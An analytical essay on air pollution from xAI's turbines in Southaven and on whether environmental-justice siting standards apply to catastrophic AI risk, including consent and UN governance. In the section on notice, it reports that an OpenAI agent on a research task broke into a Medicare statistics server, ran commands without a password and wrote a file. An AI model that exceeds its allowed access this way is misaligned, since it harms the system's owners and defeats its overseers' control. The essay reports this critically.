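| Colossus 1, 35 turbines, June 2025 | Over 2,000 | NAACP's allegation of potential emissions |
| Southaven, 27 temporary turbines, April 2026 | About 1,700 | NAACP's allegation of potential emissions |
| Southaven, temporary turbines, reported in October 2026 | Over 5,000 | NAACP's later allegation, presumably for a larger fleet |
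| Southaven, temporary turbines, April to July 2026 | About 2,100 | Estimate by Qiang and colleagues |
| Southaven, temporary turbines, after February 2026 | About 8,400 | Estimate by Gauld and colleagues |
| Southaven, 41 permanent turbines | About 400 | Annual limits in the permit |

The two research estimates cover much the same turbines and months, but the higher one, by Gauld and colleagues, is four times the other. They multiplied their satellite result by 1.78 because their method had underestimated emissions from seven other power plants by that factor. Their total implies that turbines without modern controls emitted at least 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, even if they ran at full capacity throughout. Tests elsewhere on two turbines of a type xAI uses found 0.36 and 0.38 grams. Gas deliveries to the site also fit the lower estimate, so it seems more likely. Hourly emissions data would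 help settle the question, but xAI does not publish them. By either estimate, the temporary turbines emit at least five times what the permanent plant's permit would allow, although that permit doesn't apply to them.

### Who breathes the exhaust

Qiang and colleagues compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide in 2026 with those from the same days in the two previous years. Among 656 urban locations in the United States, the increase around the turbines was the most anomalous. About 116,000 people live in the area where the increase was strongest. Of these residents, 76 percent are Black, compared with 52 percent in the Tennessee county that includes Memphis and 33 percent in the Mississippi county that includes Southaven. Some 27 percent are below the poverty line, compared with 18 percent in the Tennessee county and 10 percent in the Mississippi one. Two-thirds of the residents live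 in Tennessee, whose regulators did not authorise the turbines. The nearest official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away.

The deaths are spread much more widely. Nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles over hours as they drift. Qiang and colleagues estimate that these particles cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, with half of the deaths more than 150 kilometres away and 82 percent outside Mississippi. If Gauld and colleagues are right about the emissions, and deaths rise in proportion, the number would be about 18 a year. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or the effects of particles that the turbines emit directly.

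Selective catalytic reduction removes about 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust by passing it over a catalyst. The 2025 permit for the turbines at Colossus 1 requires it, and 14 of the 69 turbines in Southaven have it. Qiang and colleagues calculate that fitting it to the rest would prevent 88 percent of the deaths.

They also explain why nobody has required this. Fitted to a new turbine and used for 30 years, the equipment prevents about $1.50 of harm for every dollar it costs. But Mississippi authorised the turbines only temporarily, and refitting them would prevent less than 8 cents of harm per dollar over their remaining time in Southaven. A state that counted only harm to its own residents would reject the equipment even over 30 years, because the benefit would be less than 30 cents per dollar. A turbine can therefore move between temporary sites for decades without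 the equipment ever passing a cost-benefit test.

### Suing over a missing permit

The NAACP's lawsuit claims that xAI lacks permits required by the Clean Air Act, although IBTimes UK calls it a civil rights lawsuit. The NAACP does not have to prove that anyone chose Southaven because of race, or even that the pollution affects some groups more than others. That is a great advantage now that Title VI covers little beyond intentional discrimination. Congress also gave citizens a right to sue under the Clean Air Act, which President Clinton could not do through his order on environmental justice.

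In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the suit and have it dismissed, arguing that the federal government can end such suits and that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary. It also called the data centre vital to national security. Truthout reports that the Pentagon uses a version of Grok for intelligence and for choosing targets. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case. According to Mississippi Today, she wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act". She did not consider the security concerns relevant.

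On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules, partly because they don't propel themselves while operating. The EPA had taken the same view in January, according to Truthout. The case is still undecided. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government asked for permission to appeal on 30 November. If the government wins, residents could lose this tool too whenever an administration sides with the polluter.

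The suit has been slow to change anything. Turbines had been arriving for more than a year before a judge ruled on the exemption, and at that point she had still not decided the NAACP's May request to shut them down. Mississippi's regulator says that it was not a party to the case and that the ruling doesn't bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The regulator is also pursuing fines of up to $25,000 a day because the company started building on about 30 acres without water permits.

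A permit also solves only part of the problem. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November. The permit requires catalysts, which is a large improvement. But the plant will be beside the same people, and according to the company's application, it could still emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year.

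### The case for the plant

The Mississippi Free Press reports that xAI promised Mississippi economic growth, jobs and technology leadership when the board approved the permanent turbines. The company has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, which should also bring in tax revenue. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues cite research finding that data centres produce measurable local economic activity but also raise local electricity prices. Most of the new taxes would presumably go to Mississippi, while most people in the worst-affected area live in Tennessee. Memphis also gets some benefit, because Colossus 2 itself is on the Tennessee side of the state line.

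The company can also say that it is removing the dirtiest turbines. In July 2026 it agreed to remove all 69 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The state has since given some of them five more months because the permanent plant is late. Around the start of December, the Tennessee Valley Authority connected Colossus 2 to the grid. Musk said this would supply almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that figure. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, expects the new power to support two more buildings, so it may not replace much of the turbines' output.

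Qiang and colleagues find that the turbines do about as much damage per unit of electricity as the regional grid, which still burns coal, if sulphur dioxide and particles are counted as well as nitrogen oxides. This is a good answer to anyone who objects only to the total harm, but it does little to answer the people in southern Memphis, who would not have had this exhaust over their homes if the electricity had come from the grid.

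If the national security argument is sound, the country needs the computing. To justify running turbines without catalysts, the government would also have to show that fitting them would take too long. It might, since companies commenting on federal turbine rules said catalysts would defeat the purpose of bringing in power quickly. But seven of the first eight turbines in Southaven arrived with them.

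### Is there a national pattern?

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues matched 5,105 existing and announced data centre campuses to the census tracts around them. Host tracts did not have systematically lower incomes or larger minority populations. Most planned sites are rural, in tracts about a fifth as densely populated as those with no data centre. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* reports the same shift using another database, with 87 percent of operating centres in urban areas but 67 percent of planned ones in rural areas.

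The working paper is the best evidence available, but it has not been peer reviewed, and it compares tracts that contain a data centre with tracts that don't. That method hid much of the racial disparity around hazardous waste facilities, and it is least reliable in the countryside, where tracts are large. The method also uses the location of the data centre, not of the plant that powers it. The turbines in Southaven, for example, are in a different state from most of the people under their plume.

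*Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) examined the people living within a mile of 550 data centres regulated by the EPA. It found that they were disproportionately people of colour, though not usually poor, and had dirtier air than the national median. But the sample covers under a tenth of the country's data centres, and the air readings include pollution from every source. Most existing centres are also in cities, so comparing their neighbours with the whole country may overstate any disparity, as it may have done for hazardous waste facilities.

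Evidence from single states is no more conclusive. Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers* reports an advocacy group's finding that nearly half of 81 data centres in the state were in tracts scoring 7 or above on its ten-point map of environmental health. But the map puts a tenth of all tracts at each score, so 40 percent of all tracts score 7 or above. Canary Media's *After a white town rejected a data center* reports that developers in South Carolina proposed a data centre in a Black rural area after a mostly white community had stopped one. That looks like the path of least resistance, but it is only one case. A national survey of data centres' own power plants and the people downwind of them would be a better test.

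### Can companies move the burden around?

Data centres could do substantial harm to health across the US, wherever they are built. In *Health-Informed Computing*, first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate that if the industry grows quickly, US data centres could contribute to 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms in 2028, at a cost of more than $20 billion. These modelled totals cover the whole population and do not show how much of the harm falls on people living near the data centres.

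Han and colleagues want companies to count health costs when they choose sites and schedule work. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues doubt that influencing location would help much, because they attribute 97 percent of the projected growth in pollution to growth in electricity use and only 3 percent to changes in where data centres are. But the 3 percent reflects where developers plan to build, and better siting could achieve more. Suppose data centres use 100 units of electricity, half from a grid that causes $30 of harm per unit and half from one that causes $10, for a total of $2,000. If their electricity use grows tenfold with the same split, the harm rises to $20,000, and none of the increase comes from changes in location. If all the growth had been on the cleaner grid, the harm would have been $11,000.

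Companies can also move computing work between existing data centres. In *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, Li, Wierman and colleagues (2023) propose distributing users' requests among data centres to minimise the highest environmental burden on any region. They count carbon emissions and water use, and tested the method in simulations of data centres running a large language model.

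Suppose a company has 65 units of work to divide among three regions, where each unit does 2, 3 and 4 points of harm respectively. To minimise total harm, it would send everything to the first region, which would bear all 130 points. Under the rule proposed by Li and colleagues, it would send 30, 20 and 15 units, so that each region bore 60 points. The most harm any region bears would fall from 130 points to 60, but the total would rise to 180. New York faced the same choice between concentrating unwanted facilities and spreading them.

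The method suits water better than carbon because only the harm from water use is local. Companies could in principle apply it to air pollution, but a regional average would not distinguish southern Memphis from the suburbs around it. Regulators can make that distinction when they review a particular plant.

Some communities are also refusing data centres outright. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that voters across the country rejected data centre projects and initiatives on 3 November 2026. They could do so because a data centre, like a landfill, has a site, identifiable neighbours, a regulator, and a permit that officials can refuse, whereas a catastrophe caused by a model trained inside it does not.

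## Do siting standards apply to a risk that falls on everyone?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of all humanity, through an accident, misuse or a loss of human control. The exposed, meaning the people on whom the risk falls, include many who have never used a chatbot. The complaint on their behalf resembles the one from Warren County, and it has four steps:

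1. A few companies and governments create the risk.
2. The exposed include people who gain little from AI and whom nobody asked.
3. The standards that grew out of disputes over landfills and incinerators condemn imposing a risk on such people.
4. Those standards therefore condemn catastrophic AI risk too.

Hardly anyone has written about the argument that rules for siting landfills also apply to catastrophic AI risk. Some philosophers have discussed AI and global justice, and others have discussed extinction and climate justice. Anyone assessing the argument has to borrow from related work like this.

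### Who creates the risk, and how large is it?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could change their ratings. They assigned the most responsibility for nearly all of the 24 kinds of risk to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

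That supports the first premise, although the ratings did not separate who causes a harm from who could and should prevent it. The premise requires only that a few organisations decide whether to build these systems. It can hold even if others contribute to the risk, such as a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus, or the millions of customers who pay for the models. Thousands of households also fill a landfill, but the residents' complaint is still against the company and the officials who chose the site.

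The size of the risk is much less certain. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, conducted in December 2024 but published in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 answers to the same question, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from current and former staff of AI companies. The table also includes one of Saeri and colleagues' own results and a forecasting tournament they cite.

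| Whose estimate | Outcome | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
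| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Experts in the 2025 study, on "dangerous capabilities" | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |

These figures differ partly because they are answers to different questions. The threshold in the last row is low, since a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters who considered catastrophes with 800 million deaths put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

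The people answering aren't a fair sample either. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and worried researchers may have been keener to reply. On the other hand, the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts used to find people. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not", based on a University College London survey that approached more than 4,000 researchers. The three named insiders had chosen to speak publicly about the danger. All these numbers are opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record.

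The transfer argument doesn't depend on a high estimate. The EPA generally aims to reduce a person's lifetime risk of cancer from a Superfund site to between one in a million and one in 10,000. The lowest extinction estimate in the table, 3 percent, is 300 times the upper end of that range. To reject the argument at this point, someone would have to think the true figure is far lower, such as one in a million, rather than merely doubt the higher estimates.

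### Who gains, and who was asked?

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. In the second quarter of 2026, this share was 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap had grown to 12.6 percentage points, from 10.6 in the second half of 2025 according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026). IT-Online attributes the gap to poor access to electricity and the internet, a lack of digital skills, and models that work badly in local languages.

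AI use tends to rise with national income, but the relationship is loose. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that the gap in use widens sharply among countries with a GDP below $20,000 per person, and that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Singapore's rate of use is near the top at 64.3 percent, while the United States, where companies develop many of the leading models, ranks 21st at 33 percent. Thailand's rate is 13.4 percent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

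Microsoft estimates these figures from data on its own products, then adjusts them for countries where fewer people use those products. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* points out that a single visit to one of 19 tools counts as much as daily use, and that Chinese official statistics put China's use far above Microsoft's estimate of 16.4 percent. The figures are good enough to show that most people in poorer countries don't use AI, but they don't show that most AI users live in rich countries. The worldwide rate of 18.8 percent implies that about four-fifths of working-age people, and about two-thirds of AI users, live in the Global South.

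How much people use AI is also a poor measure of how much they benefit from it. A patient may benefit from a drug that AI helped to find without using a chatbot, and a translator may use AI every day while it drives down her pay. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, consider a broader range of harms and benefits, including damage from mining, surveillance, and badly paid and sometimes traumatic work preparing data. They conclude that many of the benefits go to rich countries and many of the harms to poorer ones. But they chose the cases where the injustice was clearest and didn't try to add up all the harms and benefits, so their paper is evidence that some people lose, though not that poorer countries lose overall.

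Poorer countries may have the most to gain from AI. Software that can diagnose an illness is worth more where there are few doctors, and faster economic growth matters more to people who lack clean water. If so, delaying AI to make it safer also burdens the poor. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, describes how climate policies have burdened them. For example, ethanol subsidies turned food crops into fuel and raised food prices in poorer communities, and new dams forced already marginalised people from their homes.

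This reply is strong only against delays that add almost no safety. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year in poorer countries with six billion people between them. A year's delay would mean a million more deaths there, but it would save more lives than that on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 6,000.

It also challenges only half of the second premise, because even if people in poorer countries gain a great deal, nobody has asked them. Sahebi and Formosa draw on Bradford's work to argue that the EU, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China write the rules that other countries have to follow in practice. If asked, poorer countries might say they want AI sooner, and a defender of the transfer argument would have to accept that answer.

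### Equal risk and unequal benefit

The third premise is true of some siting standards and false of others. Imagine two populations of the same size, Upland and Lowland. Companies in Upland build AI systems that have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in both.

| | Upland | Lowland |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Yearly gain from AI, per person | $9,000 | $100 |
| Each person's chance of dying, if the catastrophe kills everyone | 10,000 in a million | 10,000 in a million |
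| Each person's chance of dying, if most people survive it | 500 in a million | 2,000 in a million |

A risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone meets the standard of equal burdens. It fails the standard of burdens in proportion to benefits, because Upland gets 99 percent of the gains and only half of the risk. Dividing the risk to meet that standard would require giving each Uplander a nearly 2 percent chance of being killed and each Lowlander a chance of about 0.02 percent, which is impossible when one event kills them all.

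If Upland shared its money until everyone gained $4,550 a year, burdens would match benefits, but nobody would be any safer. Deciding how much risk is too much therefore takes a different standard, such as a minimum level of safety. Unless the risk is spread over many decades, both populations face a risk far above the limit in the earlier example of three towns, which was 150 in a million a year.

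The result also depends on how one measures a gain. If each Lowlander gained $1,000 instead of $100, Lowland would still get only a tenth of the money. But each Lowlander's gain would equal a third of their income, compared with 15 percent for an Uplander. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, as assumed earlier, Lowland would gain about twice as much as Upland, and Upland would bear more than its share. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which must concern how much poor people gain relative to what they already have.

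Now suppose the catastrophe has the same 1 percent chance but is survivable. It kills 5 percent of each population immediately. Upland has food stores, hospitals and good credit. Lowland has none of these, and another 15 percent of its people die of hunger and disease. Each Lowlander's chance of dying is now four times an Uplander's, so the risk fails the standard of equal burdens as well. Everyone is much safer than before, but the risk is shared less equally. This inequality can also be reduced without moving the hazard, since aid that prevented two-thirds of the later deaths would halve Lowland's risk.

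Jones argues that researchers who study global catastrophes overlook such differences. Her main example is climate change. The poorest countries have caused the least damage, face the worst of it and have the least money to respond. The United States produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and Africa about 3 percent. Many developing countries also spend a tenth or more of their public revenue on debt, and after a disaster they have to borrow again to rebuild.

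Jones names AI only as an area that needs this kind of research, so it remains an open question whether an AI catastrophe would follow the same pattern. Debt and weak hospitals would slow a poor country's recovery from almost any disaster, but its initial losses might be smaller than a rich country's. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and agriculture as one of the less vulnerable. An attack on payment networks might at first do more damage in Upland, while an engineered pandemic would probably do more in Lowland.

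### How a global catastrophe differs from a landfill

Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the differences between a landfill and a global catastrophe don't matter. Some of these differences weaken particular standards, and at least one strengthens the complaint.

North Carolina could have buried its contaminated soil in a different county, but nobody can choose who is exposed to a catastrophe that reaches everywhere, so there is no burden for fair share rules, lotteries or points to distribute. Refusal also helps less than it did for Chatham County. Voters who keep out a data centre avoid its exhaust, but not the risk from a model that the company trains somewhere else, so a veto protects people only if many countries use it together. Source reduction still applies and becomes more important, because the only way to lower one person's risk of extinction is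 to lower everyone's. People also still have a case for a say in the decision.

People also can't move away from a global risk, so an economist can't argue that they accepted it in return for cheaper rent, as one might of a family living beside a landfill. This strengthens the complaint against imposing the risk, but one version of that complaint is unworkable when the risk falls on everyone. Shrader-Frechette wanted people near a proposed hazard to have the right to refuse it, as patients can refuse treatment. If eight billion people each had that right, one refusal could stop any technology with global risks. Some form of collective decision has to replace individual consent, which fits better with Hunold and Young's demand that citizens take part in the process.

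The developers share the risk, at least of extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems follow human values, as saying that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, which would include them. That distinguishes them from a company that moves its asbestos plant across a border, and it weakens the charge that they impose on others a danger they would refuse for themselves.

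The fact that developers share the risk doesn't answer the complaint about benefits or consent. Passengers can object to a driver's speeding even though he shares the danger. A developer who will be rich if all goes well may also accept odds that a farmer in Lowland would not. Exposure is also unequal in disasters short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but developers as only moderately vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation.

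Another difference, though easy to exaggerate, is that the harm from AI is a probability, whereas neighbours of a polluting plant breathe something scientists can measure. The early surveys of waste sites measured distance, not exposure, and the Warren County protesters didn't know what PCBs would do to them. But regulators have records of how often landfills leak, and no such records exist for AI. Without them, officials can't build anything like CalEnviroScreen, and they will struggle to enforce a numerical safety limit when estimates of the risk run from 3 to 70 percent. Even without an exact estimate, developers have a duty to share what they know with the people at risk.

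People might also bear some of the burden before any catastrophe. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, considers Samuel Scheffler's argument that people would find it hard to value their own projects if they expected humanity to end soon after them. McLaughlin doubts this because young people who are anxious about the climate have mostly become angry and afraid without giving up. If people respond to AI risk in the same way, this burden is real for some of them but much smaller than Scheffler imagined.

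After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The principles of polluter pays, beneficiary pays and ability to pay therefore can't repair the worst outcome, and the prospect of paying compensation can't deter a company that would no longer exist. These principles can still help decide who pays for prevention, or for recovery from a disaster that people survive. Companies could also compensate people in advance for exposing them to the risk, as Modern Landfill offered to do with yearly payments in Lewiston. But Lewiston's residents could have turned the money down and kept the landfill from expanding. If people can't refuse a risk, paying them wouldn't show that they had agreed to it.

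Finally, a catastrophe that kills everyone singles out no group, so the central claim of *Toxic Wastes and Race* does not apply, and a test of disparate impact would find no disparity. McLaughlin sees a danger in going further and treating humanity as a single victim. He argues that climate justice is largely about injustices that have divided people, and that many indigenous peoples have already suffered the cultural devastation and mass death that others fear for the species. Recognition justice still applies to some extent. If a few powers make the decisions and everyone else must accept them, everyone else has a lower standing, even though the catastrophe would kill the decision-makers too.

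### Is extinction a question of justice or of safety?

The risk of extinction from AI is a matter of justice as well as safety. Sahebi and Formosa treat harms from heavy use of AI, such as the effects of its factual errors, as mainly a matter of safety, because these harms fall on rich countries that chose to use it and have the power to regulate it. They treat harms from a lack of access as a matter of justice. This division works for a chatbot's mistakes but not for a catastrophe, which could begin with heavy use in one country and kill people in another that had neither the benefits of AI nor any power to regulate it.

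McLaughlin's explanation of why extinction rarely appears in theories of climate justice is more helpful. Those theories start with a limit on how much the climate may change, and then address who should bear the costs of staying within it. Every serious proposal sets the limit well below the point of catastrophe, for instance at the point where warming would prolong global poverty. Extinction is rarely discussed because any acceptable limit already rules it out. McLaughlin thinks it becomes relevant again when governments don't keep to the limit, most promisingly as a reason that can justify protest and resistance.

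The same reasoning applies to AI. A minimum safety standard would forbid a 1 percent chance of extinction no matter how the risk and the benefits were divided, so if such a minimum were enforced, the other siting standards would add little. They matter more if nobody enforces one and companies take the risk anyway.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a standard that suits a risk that falls on everyone. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. Applied strictly, that right would forbid driving, so he allows a person's exposure to risk if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, and in return each of them gets to drive. Hansson's test doesn't require a site, a singled-out group or an actual injury, so most of the differences between a landfill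 and a global catastrophe don't affect whether it applies.

Lowland seems to fail the test. In the earlier example of the polluting plant, people in the poor city would accept one chance in 100,000 of dying for $10. At that rate, they would accept a 1 percent chance for $10,000, and a Lowlander who gains $100 a year from AI would need a century to gain that much. An Uplander would need about eleven years at the rich city's rate, which is $100 for one chance in 100,000. If Lowlanders gained $1,000 a year, they would need only ten years. All these periods are probably too short, because people usually demand far more per unit of risk when the risk is large. The comparison also has the same problem as the plant example, which is that poorer people accept less because they have less. But it shows that the result for Lowland depends heavily on whether AI brings large gains to poor countries.

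The weak point in Hansson's test is the word "system". If the system is AI alone, a Lowlander with $100 a year has a strong complaint. A defender of the companies could say that the system is all modern technology, which has brought her vaccines and a mobile phone. But a broader definition makes it easier to excuse any particular risk, including a landfill. A narrower one seems fairer, because Lowland could have kept the vaccines without taking on the risk from AI. The defender's better argument is that growth from AI will eventually reach Lowland too. But Lowland is exposed to the risk before it receives those gains, and a catastrophe could prevent it from ever receiving them.

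## What would the standards ask of AI developers and governments?

If even part of the argument about siting applies to AI, developers and the governments that oversee them already have obligations to the people exposed to the risk. They would have to warn these people, seek some form of consent, give them a say, compensate them, reduce the hazard and find out who would be hurt most. Few laws require any of this for catastrophic AI risk, so the closest examples are mostly proposals, voluntary commitments and smaller incidents.

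### Notice and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website of Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password, read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

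OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, and it used a public address that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI should have warned those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

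Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. But up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, so a deadline of three days from then could still have left a delay of up to 58 days. A better rule would also require companies to monitor their agents while they are running. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report the most serious incidents to a state office, but doesn't require them to tell a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered.

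The Australian public waited even longer, until the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. A Services Australia official had told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Notices under the Basel Convention can also leave the public uninformed, because they go only to governments.

Basel notices at least arrive before the waste. The equivalent for a catastrophic AI risk would be telling other countries what a new model can do, and how it behaved in tests, before its developer releases it. Proposals so far concentrate on what happens after release. On the day of Albanese's announcement, the UN Security Council held a briefing on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system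 for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for international reporting.

The United States and China have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). This channel would link the two countries where most frontier developers are based, but leave out Australia. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified anyway, since Services Australia rated its impact as low.

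The main obstacle to early notice is that details of a security flaw help attackers. OpenAI uses a "Slow Track" for publishing incidents that affect third parties, partly for this reason. This risk can justify temporarily withholding details from the public, but not delaying a private warning to the organisation that has the flaw.

### Who could consent for a population?

A government could consent to AI risk on behalf of its people, as it does for imported waste, but this is hard to apply when one government refuses. If the others can proceed anyway, asking for consent is a formality. If one refusal stops everyone, little could go ahead. Even if each of the UN's 193 member states had only an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, all of them would agree only about 14 percent of the time. Any one government could also demand a large payment for its signature.

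One way to reduce the problem is to separate the risks a country can refuse on its own from those it can't. Australia, for example, could forbid AI agents to enter its government systems without permission, and a breach would then violate a clear refusal. But no country can keep out an engineered pandemic that starts elsewhere, so states would have to agree on a limit for such risks together and accept being outvoted.

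The voting rule would matter a great deal. One vote per state could give a few thousand people as much say as a billion, while votes in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the votes. Requiring majorities of both states and population would protect small countries and large populations, but it would not help people whose own government ignores them, such as the victims of the dumping in Abidjan.

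Under the Basel Convention, a country can refuse hazardous waste sent to it. Existing institutions that could limit AI risk come closer to the opposite arrangement. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China, which produce most of the risk, are permanent members and can veto a limit on it. Most of the states exposed to the risk have no vote on the Council.

### Seats without powers

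Countries without frontier AI developers have recently gained a role in AI governance at the UN. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. No more than two panel members may share a nationality, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the experts chosen in February 2026 include people from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The United States and China have two each.

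Neither body can require anything of a developer. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and both bodies must leave out military AI. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. Before the General Assembly reviews the arrangement, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must seek "common understandings" among governments about priorities. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026).

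The UN says the Dialogue "corrects" an imbalance in which the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). Giving those countries an equal right to speak is a real improvement, but the decisions that create the risk are still made in the United States and China, which have 75 percent and 15 percent, respectively, of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the panel's first findings (The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*).

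In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that they wanted a way for governments to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed this to keep the panel independent. Their concern was reasonable, because governments may nominate people who will tell them what they want to hear. The panel is not fully independent of companies either, since four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms.

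Recognition justice would also require organisers to consider whose knowledge counts. The Security Council's four invited speakers were Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). None came from a poorer country. A UN-backed commission on AI launched in July 2026 includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft, but nobody from civil society (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

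Asking the people exposed to AI risk what they want might change the agenda. In more than 1,500 written submissions to the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Someone who demands safety on behalf of poor people may therefore be misrepresenting what those people's governments want, and perhaps what the people themselves want. Paying to train auditors in the Global South would serve both capacity and safety. Song Haitao, a member of the panel, told the Dialogue that countries there generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards.

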